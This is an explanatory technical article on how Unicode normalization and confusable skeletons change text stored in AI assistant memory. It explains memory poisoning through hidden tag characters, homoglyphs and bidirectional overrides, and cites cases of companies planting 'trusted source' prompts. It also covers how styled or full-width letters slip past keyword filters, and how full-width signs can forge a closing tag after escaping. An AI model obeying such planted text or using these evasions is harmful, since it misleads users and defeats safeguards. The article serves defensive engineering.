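# What Unicode normalization and confusable skeletons remove from text stored in AI memory

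## How text reaches an assistant's memory, and what it can carry unseen

Unicode normalization rewrites text so that different encodings of the same character, or of closely related characters, become identical. The Unicode Consortium, which assigns a number to each character that computers exchange, defines several normalization forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most in practice. NFC unifies different encodings of the same character, such as é, which can be encoded as one number or two. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary characters. A separate Consortium document, Unicode Technical Standard #39 (UTS #39), covers letters that merely look alike. It provides the confusables table, a data file that maps characters to those they resemble, and an algorithm that converts any string into a second string called a skeleton. A program can compare the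 skeletons of two strings to test whether the strings look alike.

These operations are older than today's AI assistants. Programmers used them to search and match text and to catch fake names, and some now also run them on web pages, emails and documents before an assistant stores the text. They hope the stored text will be roughly what a person would have seen on the screen. Each operation changes some characters, leaves others unchanged and damages some legitimate text.

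### Memory and retrieval stores

A language model works from its context, which is the instructions, messages and documents that the surrounding software supplies for the current request. Nothing carries over to the next session unless it is stored outside the model. Assistant memory is one such store. Software writes entries to it in one session and copies them into the context in another. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists user profiles, long-term preferences, task history and behavioural instructions among the usual contents. Some developers keep these in vector databases, which index passages by numerical representations of their meaning. Others use plain files, such as MEMORY.md in the personal agent OpenClaw.

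A retrieval store does a similar job for documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a database that someone filled beforehand, say with a company's manuals, and adds to the context the passages that best match the user's prompt.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes how outside text enters memory, using the example of an office assistant that watches an inbox. An incoming email triggers the agent, which processes the message and stores it as a summary, as extracted facts, as a record of steps that worked, or word for word, depending on the design. The agent tags the entry by content and links it to related ones. When the user later makes a request, the agent typically compares the request's tags with those in the store and copies the matching entries into its context. The steps between receiving a text and storing it are called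 the memory write path, and they include character cleaning if a developer has added it.

A verbatim entry keeps every character of the email, including invisible ones. A summary contains only what the model wrote, but the model had the original email in its context, so hidden material may have influenced the summary without appearing in it.

A stored entry matters more than a single prompt because the assistant reads it again. An instruction hidden in one conversation typically loses its effect when the conversation ends. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, who contrasts this with memory, where the assistant may recall a planted falsehood weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in. Users are unlikely to catch it in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues assume that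 people do not routinely inspect the store, since the chat window does not show it, a vector database is hard to read by eye, and the volume grows from week to week. They also describe a loop in which stored entries become part of the agent's context, and the agent then uses that context to edit the store.

Planting an entry in an assistant's memory is easier than getting it to affect what the assistant later does. In laboratory tests by Torres and colleagues on five agents and four language models, planted material reached the memory about 98% of the time on average and influenced a later task about 60% of the time. Even 60% is high for an attack that requires only sending an email.

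Microsoft (2026) documented real-world attempts by companies to plant promotional claims in assistants' memory. It reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The prompts were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate, and the effect varied between assistants and over time.

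Those prompts consisted of ordinary words in ordinary letters, so no Unicode operation would have stopped them. The case does show that people with something to sell already write for assistants' memory, and Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as another way to get text into that memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a scenario that the security company Forcepoint built around such a page. A travel page contains a paragraph, sized and positioned so that no person will see it, that names a particular firm as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant's text extractor doesn't distinguish hidden text from visible text, the assistant stores the claim as a fact, and a month later it recommends the firm to a user with a cancelled flight. The page layout hides the text in this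 scenario, but characters can also hide text, and then the hidden part stays with the rest wherever software copies it.

### What a person sees and what software receives

A code point is the number that Unicode gives to a character, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. For example, the letter A is U+0041 (MDN, *Code point*). Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium released on 16 September 2026, brings the number of encoded characters to 172,808.

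A glyph is the shape that appears on screen or on paper, and one character can have several. The Cyrillic letter п, U+043F, customarily has one italic shape in Russia and another in Serbia, according to the *General Structure* chapter of the Unicode Standard.

Computers store and send code points as bytes, most often in the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for each character in ASCII, the old 128-character set that covers English, and two to four bytes for every other character. The Cyrillic letter Ф, U+0424, becomes the two bytes D0 A4.

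Unicode's General_Category property sorts code points into classes such as uppercase letter, decimal digit or space. The zero-width space, U+200B, belongs to Cf, the class for format characters, which are invisible but affect their neighbours. Searching for Cf helps programmers find invisible characters, but it misses variation selectors, which are also invisible and choose between drawn forms of the character before them. Unicode classes these as Mn, together with accents.

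A language model processes text in tokens, each of which can be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the example of "red", "Red" and " red" with a leading space, which a reader would call the same word but a model's encoding can represent as different tokens.

A person reading a screen meets only glyphs. To draw them, a program maps code points to shapes and lays the shapes out, and a character without a shape leaves no mark of its own. Text extractors, search indexes and the software that cuts text into tokens skip the drawing. They work on the code points, or on the UTF-8 bytes, which carry the same information. For them an invisible character is as much a part of the text as a visible one, and two letters that share a shape remain two different numbers. (An assistant that works from a screenshot is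 in the person's position, since it receives the drawn page.)

The order of characters in memory can also differ from their order on screen. Memory holds Unicode text in logical order, which is roughly the order of typing. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often share a line with Latin letters, so the software that displays the text has to work out a separate order for the screen.

### Compatibility characters, homoglyphs and invisible characters

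The characters that cause trouble on the memory write path fall into three groups, according to how the screen misleads.

Compatibility characters are those that Unicode lists as variants of one or more other characters. For example, superscript two (U+00B2) is a variant of the digit 2. Many exist so that text in older character sets could be converted to Unicode and back without loss, while others are symbols in their own right, for instance in mathematics or phonetics. The strict term for these characters is "compatibility decomposable characters". The Unicode Consortium also uses "compatibility characters" more loosely, for characters such as box-drawing lines that have no listed equivalent, but programmers commonly use it for the strict set, which is the set NFKC replaces.

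Homoglyphs are different letters that look the same, such as Cyrillic а (U+0430) and Latin a (U+0061). In most fonts, readers can hardly tell Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron apart. The Unicode Consortium gives each its own code point because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them.

Invisible characters have no glyph, and most of them share a property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which means that software that does not support them should normally display nothing. The zero-width space, for example, marks a place where a line may break. The joiners U+200C and U+200D are also zero-width characters. Bidirectional controls, such as the right-to-left override U+202E, affect the order in which left-to-right and right-to-left text appears. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, another chapter of the standard, explains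 that layout controls of this sort are not visibly rendered but affect line breaking, word breaking and bidirectional ordering.

Tag characters are invisible and can carry whole sentences. Most positions in their block correspond to ASCII characters, with hexadecimal E0000 added to the code, and the Unicode Consortium's chart gives them names such as TAG SPACE (U+E0020) and TAG DIGIT ZERO (U+E0030). The Consortium introduced these characters to label the language of a text, a use it now strongly discourages. When it announced version 18.0, the Consortium cited research showing that attackers can also use invisible sequences of variation selectors against AI applications, and it added recommendations for making irregular uses visible.

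### The example string

A single short string can hold members of all three groups. In the notation of the Python programming language, where each backslash sequence stands for one code point, it is:

```
"\U0001D40F\u0430y\u200B\u202ElaP\u202C limit 10\u2075\U000E0074\U000E0065\U000E0061"
```

| Code points | Character | General_Category | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+1D40F | mathematical bold capital P (compatibility character) | Lu | a bold P |
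| U+0430 | Cyrillic small а (homoglyph) | Ll | a |
| U+0079 | Latin y | Ll | y |
| U+200B | zero-width space (invisible) | Cf | nothing |
| U+202E | right-to-left override (invisible) | Cf | nothing, but reverses what follows |
| U+006C, U+0061, U+0050 | Latin l, a, P | Ll, Ll, Lu | Pal |
| U+202C | pop directional formatting (invisible) | Cf | nothing, but ends the reversal |
| U+0020, U+006C, U+0069, U+006D, U+0069, U+0074, U+0020, U+0031, U+0030 | " limit 10", with its leading space (all ASCII) | Zs, Ll, Nd | limit 10 |
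| U+2075 | superscript five (compatibility character) | No | ⁵ |
| U+E0074, U+E0065, U+E0061 | tag characters for t, e, a (invisible) | Cf | nothing |

On most screens, this string appears as roughly "PayPal limit 10⁵", with a bold first letter. It seems to be a note about a limit of 100,000 at the payments company PayPal. The reader sees 16 characters, including spaces, but the string contains 22 code points when counted in Python and takes up 43 bytes in UTF-8. The second half of the company's name is stored backwards, as l, a, P, and only the override reverses it for display. After the superscript, the word "tea" is hidden in tag characters, as a deliberately harmless substitute for the instruction an attacker would put there.

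### Text to store and text to compare

Cleaning can have either of two jobs on the memory write path, and an operation that suits one may be wrong for the other.

One job is to produce the text to store. The assistant will later show this text to the user or place it in the model's context, so it must keep the meaning of the sender's visible text. In the example string, the superscript 5 must be kept because it makes the limit 10⁵, or 100,000, and the assistant will have only the stored text when it later quotes that limit.

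The other job is to produce a comparison key, a transformed copy that software uses only to test whether two texts match. Nobody reads the key, and the model never receives it. *General Structure* gives a familiar example of the difference between the two jobs: in English, A and a are distinct when a program draws text but generally not when it searches. A search program can therefore compare lowercase copies of the document and the query, leaving the document unchanged.

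Suppose a developer wants to hold back any incoming email that mentions PayPal until the user has confirmed it. A plain search for those six Latin letters finds no match in the example string, which opens with a mathematical symbol and a Cyrillic letter and has two invisible characters in the middle of the name. A comparison key that converted the name to plain "PayPal" would catch it. The filter would still work if the key also garbled the number at the end of the string, but garbling that number in the stored text would give the user a wrong limit. UTS #39 provides the skeleton for comparison only, while developers use NFC and NFKC for both comparison and storage.

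## NFC: unifying different encodings of the same character

Unicode can encode é as one code point (U+00E9) or as the letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which display software draws over the preceding letter. A program that compares strings code point by code point treats the two encodings as different. NFC converts both to U+00E9.

The two encodings of é are canonically equivalent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026; Unicode Standard Annex #15, or UAX #15) calls characters or sequences canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly. To test two strings for canonical equivalence, a program splits every character into its smallest parts, puts the accents in a standard order and checks whether the results are identical. NFC also splits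 the characters and orders the accents, then puts the parts back together.

### The algorithm, step by step

The first stage is decomposition. The software replaces each character that has a canonical mapping in the Unicode data with the sequence given there, and repeats this until no character can be split further. The Vietnamese letter ế (U+1EBF), for example, becomes ê plus an acute accent, and the ê then becomes e plus a circumflex. The 11,172 Korean syllables have no listed mappings, because a formula computes their parts from their code points. NFC uses only canonical mappings, whereas NFKC also uses compatibility mappings.

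Next, the software sorts accents and other combining marks by their Canonical_Combining_Class, a number from 0 to 254 that every code point has. Letters, digits and format characters have class 0, and any code point of class 0 is called a starter. Ordinary marks have class 230 if they go above the letter and 220 if they go below it. The software swaps two neighbouring code points if both have a class above 0 and the first has the higher class, and it repeats this until no such pair is left.

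The Unicode Consortium's core standard explains that combining classes reflect how marks share the space around a letter. A dot above and a dot below do not overlap, so their order in memory makes no visible difference and the algorithm can reorder them. Two marks above a letter are stacked, with the first one nearest the letter, so their order is visible. Because they share class 230, the algorithm never swaps them.

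In the last stage, composition, the software works from left to right and pairs each character with the nearest starter before it. If Unicode has a single character for that pair, the software replaces the starter with it and deletes the mark. A mark cannot merge with the starter if another mark of the same class remains between them.

Here are the three stages for both encodings of é, and for a d with one dot above and one below:

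| Stage | é as one code point | é as two code points | d with two dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+1E0B U+0323 |
| After decomposition | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0064 U+0307 U+0323 |
| After sorting | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 |
| After composition | U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+1E0D U+0307 |

The é has only one accent, so there is nothing to sort. The other letter starts as ḋ (U+1E0B) followed by a separate dot below. Decomposition splits off the upper dot, which leaves the classes in the order 0, 230, 220, and sorting moves the lower dot forward. Composition then merges the d with the lower dot to make ḍ (U+1E0D). Unicode has no single character for a d with both dots, so the upper dot is now the separate one. Any other encoding of the same d becomes the same two code points.

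When a letter has two marks above it, their order matters. NFC converts Ē followed by a grave accent into the single character Ḕ (U+1E14), but leaves È followed by a macron as two code points because no single character represents E with a macron above a grave accent.

NFC usually shortens text or leaves its length unchanged, but it can also lengthen it. The Consortium excludes some characters from composition, such as the Devanagari letter क़ (U+0958), so NFC always turns that letter into two code points. A stability guarantee limits the growth to three times the original length, which matters when a database field has a maximum size.

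### Singletons

Some characters, which Unicode calls singletons, have a canonical mapping to one other character instead of a sequence. Composition never restores them, so normalization always replaces them. The ohm sign (U+2126) becomes the Greek capital omega (U+03A9). The angstrom sign (U+212B) decomposes into A and a combining ring, which then compose into the Scandinavian letter Å (U+00C5). Many singletons are duplicates that came into Unicode from older, overlapping character sets, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ.

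It is hard to guess which symbols NFC will replace. The micro sign (U+00B5), as in µm, is a second encoding of the Greek letter mu, just as the ohm sign is a second encoding of omega. NFC replaces the ohm sign but not the micro sign, which has only a compatibility mapping. The Greek question mark (U+037E) is a singleton, so NFC replaces it with an ordinary semicolon, and a filter that looks for semicolons before normalization will miss it.

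### What NFC does to some Japanese names

Most singletons are CJK compatibility ideographs, which are variant or duplicate forms of Chinese characters used in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Despite the word "compatibility" in their name, their mappings are canonical, so both NFC and NFKC replace them. The Unicode Consortium's official names list gives each mapping. For example, U+FA19 becomes U+795E (神, "god"), U+FA1B becomes U+798F (福, "good fortune") and U+FA45 becomes U+6D77 (海, "sea"). The source code of the Perl programming language includes a copy of the Consortium's exclusion file, which also lists characters from the CJK Compatibility Ideographs block under "Singleton Decompositions".

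The two forms of such a character can look different. U+FA19 is the traditional form of 神, with 示 on the left where the modern Japanese form has ネ. *Stabilizing CJK Compatibility Ideographs through the use of Standardized Variants* (Lunde, 2012) lists 89 of these characters and marks more than 50, including the three above, as *jinmeiyō* kanji, which the Japanese government permits in given names. If an email contains a customer's name with the traditional 神, encoded as U+FA19, NFC changes the character to U+795E in the stored text, and a Japanese font will normally draw that in the modern form. The name is still recognisable, but it no longer has the form that the customer's family registered, and an assistant that copies it into an official document may introduce a mismatch.

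No program can reliably undo the change. For instance, U+FA5D and U+FA5E both become U+8279, so a program can't tell from the result which of them, if either, the sender used. NFC leaves twelve characters in the same block unchanged because they have no mapping. One of these is 﨑 (U+FA11), a variant that occurs in surnames such as Yamazaki.

Many of these characters exist so that text can be converted to and from older standards without loss, and NFC also defeats that purpose. *Every character has a story #32* (2010) reproduces an exchange about U+FA47, which exists for compatibility with the Japanese standard JIS X 0213. One correspondent objects that normalization prevents this round-trip conversion. The person replying agrees that this is basically correct and puts "design flaw" in quotation marks. UAX #15 had already stated in 1999 that all normalization forms replace singletons.

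Unicode has since adopted Lunde's proposal to encode the variant as the ordinary character followed by a variation selector, for example U+795E U+FE00. Normalization does not change this sequence. The code chart in the Unicode Consortium's *CJK Compatibility Ideographs* (2024) prints such a sequence next to each character's canonical equivalent. A developer who needs to keep the recorded form can convert U+FA19 to that sequence before running NFC. However, the font has to support the sequence, and a later cleaning step might delete the invisible variation selector.

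### What NFC leaves unchanged

NFC changes nothing in text that consists only of ASCII, or only of Latin-1, the first 256 code points, which cover most Western European languages. It also leaves all the characters that an attacker is most likely to use:

- Full-width letters such as Ａ (U+FF21) have only compatibility mappings, like the other stylistic variants that NFKC replaces.
- Homoglyphs such as Cyrillic а have no mapping to the letters they resemble. The ohm sign and omega also look alike, but NFC merges them because Unicode treats them as the same character, whereas Cyrillic а and Latin a are different letters.
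- Zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and tag characters have no mapping at all, and as starters they never move.

The example string therefore goes through all three stages without a change. Its bold P and its superscript five have compatibility mappings, which NFC ignores, and no other character in it has a mapping of any kind. All 22 code points have class 0, so there is nothing to sort, and no neighbouring pair has a composed form. With the string in a variable `s`, Python confirms the result:

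```
import unicodedata
unicodedata.normalize("NFC", s) == s    # True
```

The reversed "Pal" and the hidden "tea" are still in place.

### Joining normalized passages

Two strings can each be in NFC while the string made by joining them is not. The Unicode Consortium gives the first two of these examples in a table in UAX #15, and the third in its discussion of which characters are safe to join at:

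| First string | Second string | NFC of the joined string |
|---|---|---|
| a | combining circumflex (U+0302) | â (U+00E2) |
| Korean consonant ᄀ (U+1100) | vowel ᅡ (U+1161) and final consonant ᆨ (U+11A8) | the syllable 각 (U+AC01) |
| ă (U+0103) | combining ogonek (U+0328) | ą (U+0105) and combining breve (U+0306) |

In each row, the second string begins with a character that can combine with the end of the first. Simply joining the strings puts that character next to the end of the first string without combining them.

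Retrieval software regularly splits documents into passages and later rejoins them. If the software normalizes the text to NFC before splitting it, this is harmless, because any part of an NFC string is also in NFC and joining the parts in order restores the original. Splitting before normalizing can leave the rejoined text outside NFC. Suppose a document encodes the é of "café" as e plus a combining accent, and a fixed-length cut falls between the two. The first passage then ends in a plain e and the second begins with the accent, and NFC changes neither passage. When the software rejoins them, the word looks right but contains five code points, so a search for the four-code-point "café" doesn't find it.

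Deleting a character from the middle of a string has the same effect, because it joins the text on either side. If a zero-width space separates an e from an accent, NFC leaves all three code points unchanged. Once another step deletes the space, the e and the accent are adjacent, and the text is no longer in NFC.

A developer can avoid the problem by running NFC again after every join or deletion, which leaves already normalized text unchanged. In a long string, only the characters around the join can change, so the software can find the nearest character on each side that normalization never affects and normalize only the text between them. A line break is one such character, so NFC passages separated by line breaks, as they often are in a model's context, stay in NFC when joined.

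### Matching and deduplication, but not security

Applying NFC when text is written to memory makes equivalent text match. Many stores skip passages they already have, which they often detect by comparing short fingerprints computed from the bytes. Two copies of a French email that differ only in how they encode é have different fingerprints, so the store would keep both. After NFC, the fingerprints match. NFC also helps searches for exact words, if the software normalizes the query too. For example, the Finder on Apple's computers decomposes file names, so a file called "résumé" may arrive with its accents as separate code points, while the user's query encodes each accented letter as a single code point.

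The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and advises that every comparison a user can notice should work as if both strings were in NFC. This takes little processing, because most text is already in NFC and checking for that is much faster than converting. Storing text in NFC is also safe for most languages, because canonically equivalent strings should look the same. If the exact form of Japanese names matters, a developer can store the original text and use NFC only for the comparison key.

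NFC is not a security filter. One of its design goals is to leave unchanged any character that plays no part in composition or decomposition, including every character that hides or disguises something in the example string. A filter that looks for "PayPal" still fails on that string after NFC. Checking that incoming text is in NFC doesn't help either, because the example string already is.

A sender can stop NFC from unifying two encodings by inserting the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), an invisible starter. Writers can place it between two marks to keep them in a particular order, as some Biblical Hebrew text requires. Putting it between an e and its accent prevents composition. The result normally still looks like é but remains three code points, so a store that relies on NFC to find duplicates will treat it as new text.

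Untrusted text can also strain the normalizer. UAX #15 describes a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts, a dot below and a digit 3. Normalization moves the dot directly after the 2, so the software has to read all 10,003 characters before it can output the sorted result. For systems with limited memory, the annex defines a Stream-Safe Text Format, which allows at most 30 such marks in a row and inserts a combining grapheme joiner to break up longer runs.

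## NFKC: replacing stylistic variants with ordinary characters

NFC leaves the bold P and the superscript five in the example string unchanged because Unicode links them to P and 5 only by compatibility equivalence, which is weaker than canonical equivalence. The Unicode Consortium defines compatibility equivalence as a relation between characters, or sequences of characters, that represent the same abstract character but may differ in appearance or behaviour. Canonically equivalent strings should look identical on screen, while compatibility-equivalent strings often look different. Whether the difference matters depends on the text. A bold 𝐏 (U+1D40F) is probably decoration in a marketing email but may stand for a vector in a physics paper.

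NFKC ignores that distinction. It converts compatibility-equivalent strings to the same string, whatever the writer meant by the variant.

### A different first stage

NFKC differs from NFC only in its first stage, decomposition. NFC applies only canonical mappings, while NFKC also applies compatibility mappings. The Unicode data marks each compatibility mapping with a tag in angle brackets, such as `<font>` for a change of typeface. The entry for the bold P is `<font> 0050`, while the entry for é is `0065 0301`, which has no tag and is therefore canonical.

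The letter ẛ (U+1E9B), an old-fashioned long s with a dot above, shows the difference:

| Stage | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+1E9B | U+1E9B |
| After decomposition | U+017F U+0307 | U+0073 U+0307 |
| After sorting | U+017F U+0307 | U+0073 U+0307 |
| After composition | U+1E9B (ẛ) | U+1E61 (ṡ) |

NFC and NFKC both split the dot from the long s with dot above (U+1E9B). NFKC also replaces the long s (U+017F) with an ordinary s, because the long s has a compatibility mapping. Composition then puts the dot back on the letter, which is a long s in NFC and an ordinary s in NFKC.

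Composition never restores a compatibility character. If a document contains "oﬃce" with the single character ﬃ (U+FB03), NFKC produces "office" with three separate letters, and no later normalization brings the ligature back. Running NFC before or after NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone. If one library on the memory write path applies NFKC, the stylistic variants are gone for every later step.

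### What the mappings replace

In Unicode 16.0, 3,832 characters had a compatibility mapping. NFKC also replaces the 1,120 characters that NFC always replaces, and a few like ẛ whose parts have compatibility mappings, so it changes nearly 5,000 characters in all. A developer can repeat the first count in Python, which gives 3832 with Unicode 16.0 data and may give slightly more with later versions:

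```
sum(unicodedata.decomposition(chr(c)).startswith("<") for c in range(0x110000))
```

The Unicode Consortium uses sixteen tags. Here they are with an example of each type, taking the four tags for positional forms together:

| Type of mapping | Tag | Example | After NFKC | Characters in Unicode 16.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font variant | font | 𝐏 (U+1D40F) | P (U+0050) | 1,230 |
| Full-width | wide | Ａ (U+FF21) | A (U+0041) | 104 |
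| Half-width | narrow | ｶ (U+FF76) | カ (U+30AB) | 122 |
| Circled | circle | ① (U+2460) | 1 (U+0031) | 240 |
| Superscript | super | ⁵ (U+2075) | 5 (U+0035) | 249 |
| Subscript | sub | ₂ (U+2082) | 2 (U+0032) | 64 |
| Fraction | fraction | ½ (U+00BD) | 1⁄2 (U+0031 U+2044 U+0032) | 20 |
| Ligature and miscellaneous | compat | ﬁ (U+FB01) | fi (U+0066 U+0069) | 720 |
| Squared | square | ㎏ (U+338F) | kg (U+006B U+0067) | 286 |
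| Positional form | initial, medial, final, isolated | ﻋ (U+FECB) | ع (U+0639) | 731 |
| No-break | noBreak | no-break space (U+00A0) | space (U+0020) | 5 |
| Vertical layout | vertical | ︷ (U+FE37) | { (U+007B) | 35 |
| Small form | small | ﹤ (U+FE64) | < (U+003C) | 26 |

Full-width and half-width characters come from East Asian computing, where Latin letters could fill a whole character cell and Japanese katakana could shrink to half of one. Squared characters fit a short word or unit into a single cell. The positional forms are mostly Arabic letters, which change shape depending on their place in a word. Older character sets gave each shape its own code, but modern software applies the correct shape when it displays the text. Arabic text therefore usually loses nothing when NFKC replaces the positional forms with ordinary letters. The compat tag covers the remaining cases, such as the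 Roman numeral Ⅳ (U+2163), which becomes the letters IV, and the ellipsis … (U+2026), which becomes three full stops.

NFKC, like every normalization form, leaves ASCII text unchanged. NFC also leaves Latin-1 text unchanged, but NFKC replaces 14 Latin-1 characters, including the no-break space, ², ½ and the micro sign, which all appear in ordinary Western European emails.

Most compatibility mappings are a few characters long, but the longest, for ﷺ (U+FDFA), is 18. This single character represents an Arabic phrase that Muslims write after the name of the Prophet. NFKC expands it from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. A text of 1,000 ﷺ characters would pass a limit of 2,000 characters per memory entry and then expand to 18,000, so a length check belongs after NFKC.

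### Plain letters for filters and searches

The promotional prompts that Microsoft collected asked assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. A developer might respond with a keyword rule that holds back any incoming text containing "trusted source". A sender can get around the rule by writing the phrase in mathematical bold or full-width letters, which people read without difficulty but which have entirely different code points. NFKC turns both versions into the phrase that the rule looks for:

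```
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "𝐭𝐫𝐮𝐬𝐭𝐞𝐝 𝐬𝐨𝐮𝐫𝐜𝐞")    # 'trusted source'
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "ｔｒｕｓｔｅｄ　ｓｏｕｒｃｅ")    # 'trusted source'
```

The second version also has a full-width space (U+3000) between the words, which NFKC converts to an ordinary one.

NFKC can help screening classifiers, models that label incoming text as safe or suspicious, for a similar reason. A classifier works on tokens, and a word in mathematical bold produces different tokens from the same word in plain letters. After NFKC, the classifier receives the ordinary tokens, which are likely to be far more common in its training data. The developer doesn't have to list the variants, because the Unicode data already covers bold, italic, script, circled and full-width letters.

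NFKC has an established use in checking user names. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* (paultendo), a developer recommends applying it first, so that a name typed in full-width letters becomes the same name in ordinary letters and the site doesn't have to reject it.

NFKC also improves retrieval. Text copied from a PDF sometimes contains the ligature ﬁ, and a search for "finance" misses the word until NFKC separates the letters. In Japanese, the katakana ガ ("ga") can be encoded as one character or as カ plus a voicing mark, and either part of that pair can be half-width. UAX #15 lists five such encodings. NFC reduces them to four different strings, and NFKC reduces them to one.

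### Stored facts that change value

What helps a search can ruin a number. NFKC drops the raised position of an exponent and leaves the digit next to its neighbours:

| Before | After NFKC | What happens to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 105 | 100,000 becomes one hundred and five |
| 2⁻³ | 2−3 | one eighth becomes a subtraction |
| 1½ hours | 11⁄2 hours | one and a half becomes eleven halves |
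| $20¹ (with a footnote) | $201 | the footnote number joins the price |
| ①2 tablets (first step in a list) | 12 tablets | the step number joins the dose |
| 5º (Spanish for "fifth") | 5o | the ordinal sign becomes a letter that resembles a zero |

NFKC turns 1½ into 11⁄2 because it replaces ½ with three characters and puts no space before them. The middle character is the fraction slash (U+2044). Some software draws the digits on either side of this slash as a fraction, so it may display the result as 11 over 2, or five and a half. A search for "1/2" also fails, because the fraction slash is not the ASCII slash.

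These errors are hard to catch later because the output usually looks normal. An assistant that finds "limit 105" in its memory can't tell whether the original was 10⁵ or 105, because NFKC produces 105 from both.

Many other replacements are harmless. H₂O becomes H2O and m² becomes m2, which most readers will understand. Mathematical text is more easily damaged because authors use typefaces to tell symbols apart. In physics, for example, ℋ (U+210B) often stands for the Hamiltonian and H for a magnetic field, but NFKC makes both H.

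NFKC can also change spacing. French writers often separate thousands with a narrow no-break space (U+202F), which keeps the two parts of "10 000" together. NFKC replaces it with an ordinary space, so software that splits documents at spaces may cut the number in two. NFKC also turns the free-standing acute accent ´ (U+00B4), which some people type instead of an apostrophe, into a space followed by a combining accent, so "don´t" becomes two words.

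### Screening a copy and storing the original

The Unicode Consortium warns in UAX #15 that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares NFKC to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps software find the core meaning but isn't always an appropriate change to the text. Its normalization FAQ recommends NFKC for identifiers, such as user names, especially where security is a concern. User names seldom contain an exponent that anyone needs, but emails and web pages are arbitrary text, and an email about payment limits may well contain one.

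The warning is there because NFKC removes distinctions and cannot be reversed. Both problems matter for text that an assistant will quote to its user, but much less for a screening copy, where a false match only means that the user has to answer an unnecessary question. It therefore makes sense to use NFKC for the screening copy and to store the text in NFC or its original form.

One reasonable argument for storing the NFKC version anyway is that the model would then receive exactly the text that passed the filter. With a separate copy, the filter checks plain letters while the model later receives bold ones. This does little harm with styled letters, because the filter has checked the more readable version. But a rule that looks for a trademark sign will miss it in the copy, because NFKC has already changed ™ to TM. The developer can run the filter on both versions and skip the second run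 when NFKC changes nothing, which Python's `unicodedata.is_normalized` function can test.

Some developers may still want plain letters in storage, such as to make searching easier. They can use the tags to apply only some of the mappings, converting font variants and full-width letters while leaving superscripts and fractions alone. They can also rewrite exponents as markup before running NFKC, which leaves ASCII text such as "10^5" unchanged. Both methods avoid the worst errors with numbers, but neither suits every text, because a few mathematical authors need their bold letters.

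### ASCII syntax that appears after the check

Programs give special meaning to certain ASCII characters. In HTML, a less-than sign opens a tag, and in many data formats a quotation mark ends a piece of text. NFKC can create these characters where there were none. It converts the full-width less-than sign ＜ (U+FF1C) to <, the full-width quotation mark ＂ (U+FF02) to ", and the full-width backslash ＼ (U+FF3C) to \. Some less obvious characters do the same. The two-dot leader ‥ (U+2025) becomes two full stops, which in a file path mean "go up one folder", and ℀ (U+2100) becomes "a/c", with a real slash. (The curly quotation marks of ordinary typography have no mapping and stay as they are.)

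A filter that runs before NFKC will miss all of these. html-sanitizer, a Python package that removes every HTML tag not on a list of permitted ones, had this problem. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Arbitrary HTML present after sanitization because of unicode normalization* (2024), the package's default settings applied NFKC after the cleaning. An attacker could write a forbidden tag with full-width less-than and greater-than signs, for example ＜script＞. The cleaning stage treated this as text and let it through. NFKC then turned the signs into ASCII, which left a working tag in the output.

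GitHub rated the flaw as high severity, while *CVE-2024-34078* (2024), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it as medium, at 6.1 out of 10. Version 2.4.2 fixed it. Users of older versions could switch off the final normalization or apply NFKC themselves before the cleaning. With the second remedy, the cleaning stage receives the real signs and removes the tag. The final NFKC then has nothing to convert, because running NFKC on its own output changes nothing.

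Searchlight Cyber found the same mistake in DNN, a system for managing websites, and describes it in *Abusing Windows, .NET quirks, and Unicode Normalization to exploit DNN (DotNetNuke)* (2025). Cyber Security News' *DNN Vulnerability Let Attackers Steal NTLM Credentials via Unicode Normalization Bypass* explains that full-width full stops and backslashes passed the security check and only afterwards became their ASCII counterparts. Attackers with no account on the site could use this to steal Windows login credentials.

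An assistant's memory can be attacked in a similar way. Suppose the software wraps each stored email in tags so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. To stop senders from forging the closing tag, the software first escapes every less-than sign, replacing it with a harmless code. If NFKC runs afterward, a sender can write ＜/email＞ with full-width signs, which NFKC will turn into a real closing tag. The rest of the email then appears outside the tags, where the model may take it for an instruction. The software should therefore escape the text after any normalization.

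Python's `urlsplit` function, which divides a web address into its parts, similarly converts the part with the site's name to NFKC and rejects the address if the conversion produces a slash, an at sign or another separator. However, according to the entry on CVE-2026-25673 in Vulners, a database of software flaws, the web framework Django called `urlsplit` on addresses that users submitted. On Windows, the normalization was so slow for certain characters that a remote attacker could use it for a denial-of-service attack.

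### Cyrillic а and the example string

NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic а (U+0430) to Latin a, because Cyrillic а is a separate letter, not a stylistic variant of the Latin one. NFKC keeps letters in their own alphabet even when it removes their styling. For example, the mathematical bold Greek alpha 𝚨 (U+1D6A8) looks like a bold Latin A, but NFKC turns it into the plain Greek Α (U+0391).

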